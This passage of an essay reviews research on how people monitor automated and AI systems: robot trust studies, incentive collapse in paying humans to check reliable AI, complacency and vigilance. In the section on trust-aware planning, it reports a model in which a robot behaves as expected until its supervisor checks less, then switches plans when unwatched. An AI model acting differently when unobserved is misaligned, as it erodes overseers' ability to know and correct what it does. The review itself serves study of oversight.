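Zahedi and colleagues tested the idea in a second study, with 26 students. Participants watched the robot step by step on a map and could leave at any point to label images for points. Everyone received $5 for taking part, plus 60 cents for every 100 points. The robot's safe plan took 29 steps. The researchers told everyone that the robot adjusted to how long they watched, and that watching too little could lead to risky behaviour in both the current round and the next. They also told half the participants that watching ten steps was the minimum for safe behaviour, but that they could ignore this recommendation.

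Over the seven rounds, participants who had the recommendation stayed closer to ten steps than those who did not, and the number of steps they watched differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.0145). In the final round, the choices of the group without the recommendation still differed significantly from ten (p = 0.004), while those of the group with it did not (p = 0.279). A further test found that the average for the group with the recommendation was within 2.5 steps of it.

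The p-values are hard to verify. Zahedi's doctoral thesis, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (2023), gives more of the statistics, but it prints the same t value, 1.78, next to both final-round results. One t value cannot produce two such different p-values for groups of the same size. With 13 people in a group, 1.78 is the usual cut-off for significance, so the thesis appears to print cut-offs instead of test results. It does the same for the first study's final trial.

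The researchers conclude that people cannot find the optimal strategy on their own, but the scoring suggests a more charitable explanation. Watching ten steps left time to earn 131 points from labelling. Participants lost about 7 points for each extra step they watched, but at least 190 for stopping one step too early. Someone unsure of the threshold would therefore have done well to watch another step if there was even a 4% chance that the robot required it. A cautious participant should have aimed above ten, but a test that measures only the distance from ten would count this as a mistake.

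The study shows that people generally follow a correct recommendation when it helps them earn more. The researchers never gave participants a wrong recommendation, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed one. They also paid both groups the same for labelling, so it does not measure the effect of outside pay. The work later appeared in a journal as *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2025).

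### When the supervisor comes to trust the robot

The trust boundary is meant for a supervisor who has no reason yet to trust the robot. In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring* (2022), Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues studied how monitoring changes as trust develops. In the experiment, which Zahedi's thesis describes in detail, 62 students chose between monitoring a robot and labelling images for ten rounds.

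Participants earned 100 points when the robot succeeded, or 200 if they were labelling at the time. If the robot failed while they were labelling, they lost 200 points. If they were monitoring it and stopped it when it went wrong, they got 50. Monitoring therefore earned more on average than labelling only if the robot's chance of failing was above about 29%. After each round, participants rated how predictable and dependable the robot was and how much they trusted it. The researchers converted the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

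| Trust score | Estimated probability of monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 57% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 28% |

Most of the decrease in monitoring comes at the top of the trust scale. Trust and monitoring are only weakly correlated overall (−0.21), so trust accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. The researchers also gave participants different tasks depending on their trust score, so some of the difference between the rows may come from the tasks rather than from trust.

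In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2023), Zahedi, Verma and colleagues model a robot that takes its supervisor's trust into account over many tasks. Zahedi's thesis explains that at each of four trust levels, the robot chooses between the plan its supervisor expects and a more efficient one that might surprise them. The expected plan raises trust by one level. The more efficient plan may lower trust if the supervisor is watching, but it raises trust if nobody is watching, since the supervisor sees only that the robot has finished the job. Trust in this model can therefore grow without the supervisor learning anything about how the robot did the work.

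In most of the settings Zahedi tried, the robot's best strategy is to follow the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and the more efficient plan at the two higher ones. It behaves as the supervisor expects until the supervisor checks less often, then switches plans. *To Monitor Or Not* had raised a similar problem for future work, in which a robot behaves safely until people stop watching and then breaks their trust when the stakes are high.

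The later model is meant to be harmless because it assumes that the robot understands the task correctly, so the less demanding plan still gets the job done when nobody is watching. Zahedi acknowledges that this will not always be true. Where the robot might be wrong, she suggests adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot does not gain more trust than it deserves.

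## Why reliable systems are expensive to have checked

An employer can keep people checking a system by paying them for correct results. This is affordable while the system makes many mistakes. As the system improves, the employer has to pay more for the same check, and the price can rise far above what the check is worth.

### Paying for correct results

Suppose that the clerk who approves payments bears none of the damage from a bad one, but the firm pays a bonus of R for every payment that turns out to be correct. As before, a check costs $0.30 in time and finds 80% of errors. It raises the chance of earning the bonus by p × q, so the clerk gains from checking only if

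**R ≥ k / (p × q).**

At an error rate of 2%, the bonus must be at least $0.30 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $18.75. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the firm must offer ten times as much, or at least $187.50.

Very little of this money pays for checking. At the 2% error rate, a clerk who checks everything earns an average of $18.68 per payment, while a clerk who approves everything unread still earns $18.38, because the program is right 98% of the time. The firm therefore pays $18.38 for the program's work and only $0.30 for the clerk's. A check is worth doing because it prevents $0.80 of damage, but no sensible firm would offer a bonus averaging $18.68 per payment to get it done.

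In economics, a rent is pay beyond what is needed to make the work worth doing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) study investment projects in which people and AI perform different tasks. In their model, better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which pushes up the worker's rent. Demand for workers can rise along with their rents.

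### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) summarises their result: a rational worker can accept the output of a rarely wrong AI without checking it, and the payments needed to prevent this grow in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate.

According to Wharton, the business school where Bastani and Cachon teach, a firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, or let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, even if people and AI working together would give the best results. It may also prefer a less reliable system because people stay more engaged with it.

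Bastani and Cachon also make a case for systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The clerk's payments show how a program that makes more errors could cost the firm less if the firm knows where to look for them. Suppose two programs each prepare 1,000 payments. The first makes two errors, which could be anywhere. The firm would have to offer $187.50 per correct payment to get the clerk to check, so it goes without checks and loses $100. The second makes five errors, but the firm knows that they are all among 20 payments in foreign currencies. The error rate among those 20 is 25%, so a bonus of $1.50 for each correct one is enough to get the clerk to check. The clerk catches four of the five errors on average, so the firm pays $28.50 in bonuses and loses $50 to the remaining error, for a total of $78.50.

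This works only if people know where the weak spots are. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI do a task as a third skill, besides reviewing its output and correcting it. A radiologist with this skill knows, for example, which diseases the AI reads well. But according to the same article, modern AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, which is the opposite of what this design needs. A firm that checks only the foreign payments will also miss the first error anywhere else.

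### How fast the pay has to grow

The bonus for each correct payment is only one way to reward accuracy. Yin and colleagues asked whether a better-designed incentive could avoid the paradox.

In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and chooses how much effort to spend on it. More effort gives a better chance of correcting an error, so q now depends on effort, but each further bit is more burdensome and helps less. The employer cannot observe effort, only which submitted answers are correct. Pay can depend on those results in almost any way, as long as another correct answer never lowers it. The employer may reward each correct answer, spot-check a random sample, compare workers with one another, or set a target for overall accuracy.

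The first theorem covers rules under which pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, for a worker who is indifferent to risk. To keep effort above a given minimum, the expected pay per task must be at least

**C / p,**

where C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. The second theorem covers every rule based on accuracy. For the same worker, expected pay must be at least

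**C × log(1/p),**

with a different constant. If the worker values each additional dollar less than the one before, this floor rises faster.

The two floors move far apart as the error rate p falls. When p drops from 2% to 0.2%, 1/p grows tenfold, while log(1/p) grows by about 60%. At one error in 50,000 answers, 1/p is a thousand times its value at 2%, while log(1/p) has less than tripled. A more complicated rule might therefore be much cheaper than a plain bonus, although there may be no rule that comes close to the lower floor. Both floors still rise without limit as p approaches zero, a result known as incentive collapse.

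### Ways around the theorems

The theorems assume that pay cannot be negative, so the worst thing the firm can do to a careless clerk is to pay nothing. Suppose instead that the firm pays a fixed wage and deducts a penalty D for every bad payment that gets through. A check saves the clerk p × q × D on average, so D must be at least k / (p × q), which is the same $18.75 or $187.50 as before. But a clerk who checks pays the penalty only when there is an error and the check misses it. The expected penalty per payment is

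p × (1 − q) × k / (p × q) = k × (1 − q) / q.

With the clerk's numbers, the expected penalty is $0.075 whether the program is wrong once in fifty payments or once in fifty thousand, because the error rate cancels out. A wage of $0.375 per payment covers that penalty and the $0.30 that the clerk's time is worth, so after deductions the firm pays an average of $0.30 per payment.

A single penalty is too large for this to work well. If the program makes one error in 50,000 payments, a clerk who checks them all misses about one error per 250,000 payments, or about one a year in a full-time job. The clerk then owes $18,750, about ten weeks' wages, despite having done everything the firm asked. The clerk may not have the money or may quit before paying, and the law may not allow the firm to deduct it from wages. A cautious person would want a much higher wage to accept the risk. Clerks who discover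 their own mistakes also have a strong reason to hide them.

Dismissal is a more common penalty than a fine, but it costs the clerk only the difference in value between this job and the next best one. For dismissal to match an $18,750 fine, the firm must make the job worth $18,750 more to the clerk than the next best one, so the clerk again receives a rent.

Another assumption is that pay depends only on whether the final answer is right. A firm that keeps the program's drafts can see which errors the clerk corrected and pay a bounty for each one. The bounty has to be $187.50 when the error rate is 0.2%, but the firm pays it only about once in 625 checks, so the average cost is again $0.30 per payment checked. Unlike a penalty, a bounty never leaves the clerk owing money.

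A clerk who earns a bounty for each error found has no reason to help the firm reduce errors, and may even be tempted to cause some. The firm also has to know the error rate to set the right bounty. If the program improves and the bounty becomes too small, the clerk stops checking, and the firm can't tell whether a month without claims was a month without errors. Yin and colleagues propose paying for the detection of planted errors, which avoids this problem because the employer decides how often those errors appear.

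The proof of the second theorem also requires a single pay rule that works at every error rate. A firm that knows the error rate can tailor the rule to it. At 0.2%, for example, the firm could pay $332.50 for every error-free batch of 500 payments, and nothing otherwise. Checking the whole batch raises a clerk's chance of the bonus from 37% to 82%. That increase is worth slightly more than the $150 that 500 checks cost. Checking only part of the batch is never the best choice, because each check is worth more when the clerk does the others too.

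The table compares these rules for a clerk who is indifferent to risk.

| Pay rule | Amount at p = 2% | Amount at p = 0.2% | Average cost to the firm per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each correct payment | $18.75 | $187.50 | $18.68 at 2%; $187.43 at 0.2% |
| Wage minus a penalty for each missed error | $18.75 | $187.50 | $0.30 |
| Bounty for each error caught | $18.75 | $187.50 | $0.30 |
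| Bonus for a batch without errors | $33.05 per 50 | $332.50 per 500 | $0.54 |

If the firm pays by the batch, it must find out whether all 500 payments were correct, and a clerk who learns that one error has slipped through has no reason to check the rest. If the program makes one error in 50,000 payments, a correspondingly large batch takes more than 400 hours to check, and almost a fifth of clerks who checked everything would get no bonus.

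So incentive collapse is a serious problem for the ordinary ways of paying for accuracy, but it does not rule out every contract. In each of the cheaper arrangements, the pay that depends on a single error or batch still grows as the system improves. The employer avoids an enormous wage bill by making the clerk's income depend on very rare events.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The theorems concern what an employer would have to pay to keep effort up. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studies how decision quality changes when the system improves and the pay stays the same.

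In one model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate who is either good or bad. A machine scores the candidate, and a more precise machine's scores are more informative. The recruiter can act on the score or make an effort C to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter investigates less often.

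The recruiter's accuracy first falls and then rises as the machine improves. With a useless machine, the recruiter always investigates and is always right, given the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. With a better but imperfect machine, the recruiter sometimes trusts a score that is wrong. A perfect machine makes investigation unnecessary. Dell'Acqua says the tension would remain if effort only helped, although the curve would look like a J instead of a U.

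Suppose that the machine only answers yes or no, that good and bad candidates are equally common, and that C is 0.2. If the machine is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 to the recruiter and investigating is worth 0.80, so the recruiter investigates and makes no mistakes. If the machine is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops investigating and gets 15% of the decisions wrong. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate machine, but the employer may not be if a bad hire harms the employer much more than it harms the recruiter.

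Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills. He told the recruiters to consider only mathematical ability, so he could compare every decision with a test result. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

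Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a perfect one, or none. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results below cover the remaining 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The results for each AI group are the average for the group without AI plus the difference Dell'Acqua estimated for that AI group.

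| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | 8.72 | 8.23 | 8.12 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they did not click to open significantly more of the information in each application.

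The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The weaker AI's advantage in correct decisions was one percentage point, and a difference at least that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.52). On the 10-point scale, which also counts how confident the recruiters were, the p-value was 0.06, or 0.05 with additional controls. Most of the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters. The abstract says that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over the group without AI was almost the same in both halves of the 32 applications.

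Even if the one-point difference is real, it was expensive. At $40.25 an hour, 11 seconds of a recruiter's time cost about $0.13, so each additional correct decision cost around $13.

### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a different lesson from the same figures. The recruiters with the 75% AI were right 75.4% of the time, so their effort added almost nothing to the AI's accuracy. Those with the 85% AI were right 74.4% of the time, about ten points less than the AI alone. In his view, the problem was that they did not defer to the AI enough. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

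In his experiment, Dell'Acqua told the recruiters with the perfect AI that its recommendations were correct in more than 99% of cases. They still went against about 15% of the recommendations, and were wrong every time. Anyone who cites the experiment as a warning against trusting AI too much also has to explain why these recruiters made so many mistakes by trusting it too little.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways besides the percentage. For instance, the better one had performed "very well" instead of "well" and made "a few" mistakes instead of "some". He suspects that the percentages had no effect, and proposes testing whether a more modest description of the better AI would keep people attentive. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

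His post also quotes an exaggerated account of the finding from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Their decisions were in fact slightly better on average, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Collins's conclusion fits this task better than it fits checking in general. The recruiters could not look up a candidate's mathematics score, so they could only compare the AI's guess with their own guess from the application, and the AI's was usually better. A clerk checking a payment, by contrast, can compare it with the invoice and see that the amount is wrong. When people can check the facts this way, an attentive person will rarely overrule a correct output, and more attention is much more likely to help.

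*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) supports parts of both positions. In its online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This agrees with Dell'Acqua's result on time, although here the AI's confidence varied from case to case. But participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions for those uncertain cases added almost no benefit.

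Moehring and other collaborators had found something similar among hundreds of professional radiologists. Wharton reports that an AI tool that outperformed about three quarters of them did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the tool's signal too little weight. They also counted some information twice because they overlooked that they and the AI were often judging the same information. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could help more if it were trained on information the radiologist does not already have. That is a reason to accept a less accurate system even if people's effort never changes.

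### When less checking is a loss

At an error rate of 0.2%, a check costs $0.30 and prevents only $0.08 of damage on average, so the $187.50 bonus is not worth paying.

An increase in the number of errors that get through is not always a loss. If the clerk bears the whole damage, he or she stops checking when the program's error rate drops below 0.75%. A small improvement that takes the program below that rate therefore raises the share of payments that go out wrong fivefold, from 0.15% to 0.75%. The total cost is $0.375 per payment just above and just below the threshold, because the time saved is worth as much as the additional damage.

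*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a jump of this kind for a worker whose output rises in proportion to effort up to a ceiling. The worker gives full effort while the AI is unreliable, then abruptly cuts back once its reliability passes a threshold, and productivity declines. As in the basic rule, the worker cuts back when the AI's error rate falls below γ/β, where γ is the cost of a unit of effort and β is what that unit produces.

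The jump does harm when the supervisor bears only part of the loss. A clerk who bears 10% of it stops checking once the program's error rate falls below 7.5%. Just above that rate, the total cost per payment is $1.05, with $0.30 in time and $0.75 in damage. Just below it, the total is $3.75, all of it damage. The total doesn't return to $1.05 until the error rate falls to 2.1%. Between 2.1% and 7.5%, people are worse off overall than they would be with the less accurate program and a clerk who still checked it.

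*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar gap between the effort a firm wants and the effort its worker gives. The firm always wants at least as much effort on each project as the worker chooses to give. Because the firm also pays for deploying the AI, it still wants some human effort at scales where the worker would give none.

The most costly cases combine a very reliable system with a very large potential loss. Suppose a bad payment costs $50,000 and the program makes two errors in 1,000 payments. Checking them all would take $300 of the clerk's time and prevent $80,000 of damage on average. But if the worst the clerk faces is a reprimand they would pay $100 to avoid, each check is worth only $0.16 to them and costs them $0.30 in time, so they will leave all 1,000 payments unchecked. A larger potential loss would not change this, because the clerk's share would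 still be $100.

Less checking may also have a cost that the basic rule leaves out, if people need practice to be able to take over when the system fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this reliability paradox. People gain skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it on the cases they leave to the AI. If the gain from a failure is φ and the loss from a case left alone is γ, they keep their skill only by working on a share of all cases equal to

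**γ / (φ × p + γ).**

If people gain 50 times as much skill from one failure as they lose from one case left to the system, they can maintain their skill by working on half of all cases when the error rate is 2%, but they must work on 91% when it is 0.2%. A firm that wants to preserve the skill therefore has to send people more cases as the system improves, even though fewer of those cases contain an error.

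The size of the effect depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct outputs. The paradox persists as long as they learn less from a correct output than from a failure. But if they learn just a tenth as much, the required shares fall to 14% and 16%, and the tenfold improvement in the system hardly affects them.

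## Choosing not to look and failing to notice

Extra pay can persuade a supervisor who doesn't check outputs to start. If a supervisor already checks but still misses errors, extra pay helps only if they would have caught those errors with more effort.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers who study how people work with machines commonly use two terms for these failures, and neither distinguishes a decision not to check from a lapse. One is complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that most definitions require that a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard or optimum demands, and performs worse as a result.

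Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can cause errors of omission, such as a radiologist missing a bleed because the tool did not flag it, or errors of commission, such as treating a bleed that isn't there because the tool reported one. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Experts are prone to both. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

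Investigators who see only a missed error may call the supervisor complacent without knowing whether he or she looked. Merritt and colleagues point out that this is somewhat circular, since investigators then treat the missed error as proof of the complacency that supposedly caused it.

Moray and Inagaki made the best-known case against this habit in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person watching several displays cannot look at them all at once, so even the best schedule will miss some faults. To call someone complacent, an investigator must therefore work out the optimal monitoring rate and show that the person looked less often. Without this step, they argued, "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

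### Working out the optimal rate

The standard laboratory task for studying complacency shows how much this calculation matters. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants keep a target centred with a joystick and pump fuel between tanks, while a program watches four gauges for malfunctions. The program corrects most of the 16 malfunctions that occur every ten minutes, and participants have to spot the rest. Any they miss disappear after ten seconds.

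Suppose the program misses two malfunctions in ten minutes, and that a glance at the gauges always reveals any malfunction present. A participant who glances every ten seconds catches both, while one who glances every 20 seconds catches an average of one. Suppose also that the participant loses one point on the other tasks with each glance. The table shows the total points lost over ten minutes from glances and missed malfunctions.

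| | Glance every 10 seconds | Glance every 20 seconds | Never glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program misses 2, each costs 20 points | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Program misses 2, each costs 50 points | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Program misses 7, each costs 20 points | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Program misses 7, each costs 50 points | 60 | 205 | 350 |

If the program misses two malfunctions that each carry a 20-point penalty, the best strategy is never to look, so a participant who never looks is not complacent, even though they catch neither malfunction. If the penalty is 50 points each, never looking is complacent, and so is looking only every 20 seconds.

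The basic rule can be applied to a single glance. With two missed malfunctions of ten seconds each, a glance has a 20 in 600 chance of finding one, so glancing is worthwhile if the loss from a malfunction is more than 30 times the loss from a glance. With seven, the ratio has to be more than about nine. When the ratio is above 30, the best strategy in both cases is to glance every ten seconds. Below 30, the best strategy depends on how reliable the program is.

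The answer would be less clear-cut with real gauges, because their pointers move even when nothing is wrong. One glance may not be enough, so a second look at the same malfunction has some value.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made a more elaborate calculation for a flight simulation of this kind and also found that the optimal strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were growing complacent.

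### Watching gauges while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used the flight simulation in two experiments with 40 people. When participants had to do all three tasks, those whose automation stayed equally reliable became much worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes.

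The 1992 report describes 24 people, who each did four half-hour sessions. The share of malfunctions the program caught stayed at 87.5% for some people and 56.25% for others, and switched between these levels every ten minutes for the rest. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the program because it was not completely reliable.

Participants with the changing program soon caught more than 80% of its failures, while those with either constant program continued to catch far fewer. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning it.

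Another explanation is that checking the gauges is more useful when reliability changes, because it also shows how well the program is currently working. A participant who has already learned a constant error rate does not need that information.

The basic rule predicts that people would check the 87.5% program less than the 56.25% program, because it left two malfunctions to find instead of seven. The researchers found no significant difference, but with only a handful of people at each level, they could easily have missed one.

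For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without warning, so participants had to find all 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period themselves. People who had worked with a constant program improved but did not catch up with the others. This may still reflect a sensible use of time, because people who seldom look are slow to discover that looking has become worthwhile. It would be hard to explain that way if they had known that the program had stopped working.

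Parasuraman and colleagues also had people watch the gauges with nothing else to do, and these people caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliability varied. They could evidently see and recognise the malfunctions. The other tasks changed what people gave up by looking, which is k in the basic rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many misses in the three-task version came from how people divided their attention.

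People who fail to check an automated display have not necessarily weighed up whether each glance was worthwhile. Merritt and colleagues describe two failed attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated display to the centre of the screen, where looking at it takes less eye movement. The main difficulty seems to be taking one's mind off the other tasks, and a better layout does little to reduce it.

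The experimenters also did not tell the participants how many points of fuel control a missed malfunction was worth. The experiment shows that people missed more failures under some conditions, but by Moray and Inagaki's standard it cannot show that they were complacent.

### Looking away from the road

Drivers may have good reason to look away when something else is steering. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested 31 people in a driving simulator at a fixed speed of 70 km/h. During each drive of about six minutes, a beep told the driver six times to change a CD. An experimenter gave each change up to six points for doing the steps correctly and up to four for speed. Drivers heard their average score after each drive, but everyone received €5 regardless of score.

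The drivers steered by themselves throughout one drive, while on another, automation took over the steering whenever they looked away from the screen for more than 1.5 seconds. With this backup, more drivers looked away between about three and twelve seconds after the beep. Their median score on the CD task rose from 8.50 to 9.00, and the median of their largest deviations from the lane centre fell from 2.49 to 1.67 metres.

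This is weak evidence of complacency. The backup never failed and the road was empty, so looking at the road could prevent almost nothing once the automation was steering. The drivers used the time for something that earned points instead. The researchers had also told them to look at the CDs while changing them, although keeping to the lane was supposed to come first. The experiment shows that people shift their attention when the automation takes over, but not whether they would shift it too far if the automation sometimes failed.

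In a third drive, the car steered itself but returned control if the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds. Drivers looked away slightly more than when they did all the steering, even though having to steer and change the CD at the same time should have discouraged them. Their largest deviations had a median of 3.14 metres. Part of the problem was that the steering wheel was not always centred when they got control back. A penalty for distraction can cause an accident if it takes effect while the driver is still distracted.

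Evidence from real roads is less alarming. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed 30 commuters for six to eight weeks in cars that could steer and keep their distance but needed constant supervision. For comparison, they had the commuters drive without the automation one day a week. Drivers did not show fatigue or fidget significantly more often when using the automation, and they tended to take control themselves when conditions were demanding.

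The cars' warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Many of these warnings mean that the driver has looked away or loosened their grip on the wheel, so drivers may have become less attentive. They may also have learned which warnings they could safely ignore. The drivers knew about the cameras, and most commutes are too short to show what happens after several hours of driving.

### When the mind is the second task

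Supervisors who have no other tasks can still think about something other than the system. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) suggests that supervisors of highly reliable systems may devote the attention they save to unrelated thoughts. Such mind wandering can be deliberate, but it can also begin without the person noticing.

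If people let their minds wander because they trust the system, they should do so more when it is more reliable. The same researchers tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) with 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Each volunteer supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, and had to order an emergency descent if the autopilot chose a course that would hit one. On one day the autopilot chose wrongly in 40% of cases, and on another in 7%. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about what the volunteer had just been thinking.

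The volunteers trusted the better autopilot more (3.8 compared with 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 5), but their minds did not wander significantly more while they supervised it. Mind wandering increased over the session, with volunteers reporting thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers during the first ten minutes and 47% during the last ten. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, and the researchers add that complacency may take longer than one session to develop.

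The volunteers still caught most of the autopilot's mistakes. The paper reports detection rates of 92% and 87% but seems to have swapped the conditions, since it lists 23 detected errors for the autopilot that made only five. With the labels reversed, volunteers caught about 4.6 of the better autopilot's five errors and 23.4 of the worse one's 27. An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, which probably drew many distracted volunteers' attention back in time, but no such signal marks an error in the middle of a long document.

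### Why attention declines

The decline of attention over time, called the vigilance decrement, has been known since Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate changed little.

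One explanation for missed signals is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, citing evidence that people rate monitoring tasks as hard work and feel more stressed afterwards. They therefore reject the older idea that people miss signals because monitoring is undemanding.

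Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) offer a different explanation in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*. Some mental processes, such as those that hold information in mind, can serve only a few purposes at a time, so using them for one task means giving up their other uses. On this account, fatigue and boredom are signals that the person could be doing something more valuable, not signs that a mental resource has run out. They reduce performance by moving attention towards the alternative.

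The two accounts make different predictions about pay. Suppose a program gets 2% of payments wrong, and the clerk's checks cost $0.30 each and find 80% of errors. A bounty of $25 per error makes a check worth $0.40 to the clerk on average, so the clerk checks. If an hour of tedium raises the full cost of a check to $0.50, the clerk stops. According to the opportunity-cost account, any bounty above $31.25 should get the clerk to check again and find 80% of errors as before. If, as the other account holds, the hour has also used up the clerk's ability to concentrate and halved the detection rate, the bounty must exceed $62.50 to get the clerk to check at all, and the clerk will still miss 60% of errors.

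The experiments provide some support for each side. In *A Multifaceted Investigation of the Link between Mental Fatigue and Task Disengagement*, Hopstaken and colleagues (2015) had people do a demanding memory task for two hours. Performance declined, then recovered when the researchers increased the rewards. If the decline came from a depleted mental resource, higher rewards should not have reversed it. Mackworth had already found a similar effect without offering money: a telephone message asking people to do better temporarily improved their detection.

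Esterman and colleagues obtained mixed results with a task that required continuous attention. In *Reward Reveals Dissociable Aspects of Sustained Attention* (2014), rewards improved overall performance but did not stop it from declining. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), the prospect of a reward reduced the decline. Defenders of the resource account can reply that motivated people draw on a reserve they would otherwise have kept, which is difficult to rule out experimentally.

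A related theory holds that self-control draws on a reserve that earlier acts of self-control deplete. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Their task was short and involved no monitoring, so the result is stronger evidence against the general theory than against the specific claim about vigilance.

So pay can probably delay or reduce the decline, at least for a while. None of these experiments lasted for weeks of eight-hour shifts, and a supervisor who gets used to higher pay may not respond to it as someone does to a surprise bonus.

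### Rare errors are easier to miss

The basic rule treats the error rate p and the detection rate q as separate, but in visual search q falls when p does, even if the targets are just as visible. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage and varying how many of the pictures contained one.

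| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that fewer tools get through when they are rare, even though searchers miss a larger share of them. A more reliable system can therefore make its supervisor worse at finding errors and still let fewer errors through. But the chance that a check finds something falls faster than the error rate. When the error rate drops from 10% to 1%, that chance drops from 8.4% to 0.7%, a factor of twelve instead of ten.

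Some of these misses are motor errors. People who press "no tool" hundreds of times in a row get used to pressing it, and may notice the tool a moment too late. When Fleck and Mitroff let people change their last answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the prevalence effect largely disappeared. An undo button is easy to add, but it helps only people who notice their error. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more realistic luggage still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves.

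Other misses come from a change in how much evidence a person demands before reporting something. Suppose a suspicious shape is r times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. If a share p of bags contains a weapon, the odds that this one does are r × p / (1 − p). With M as the cost of a missed weapon and A as the cost of a false alarm, reporting the shape is the better choice when

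**r > ((1 − p) / p) × (A / M).**

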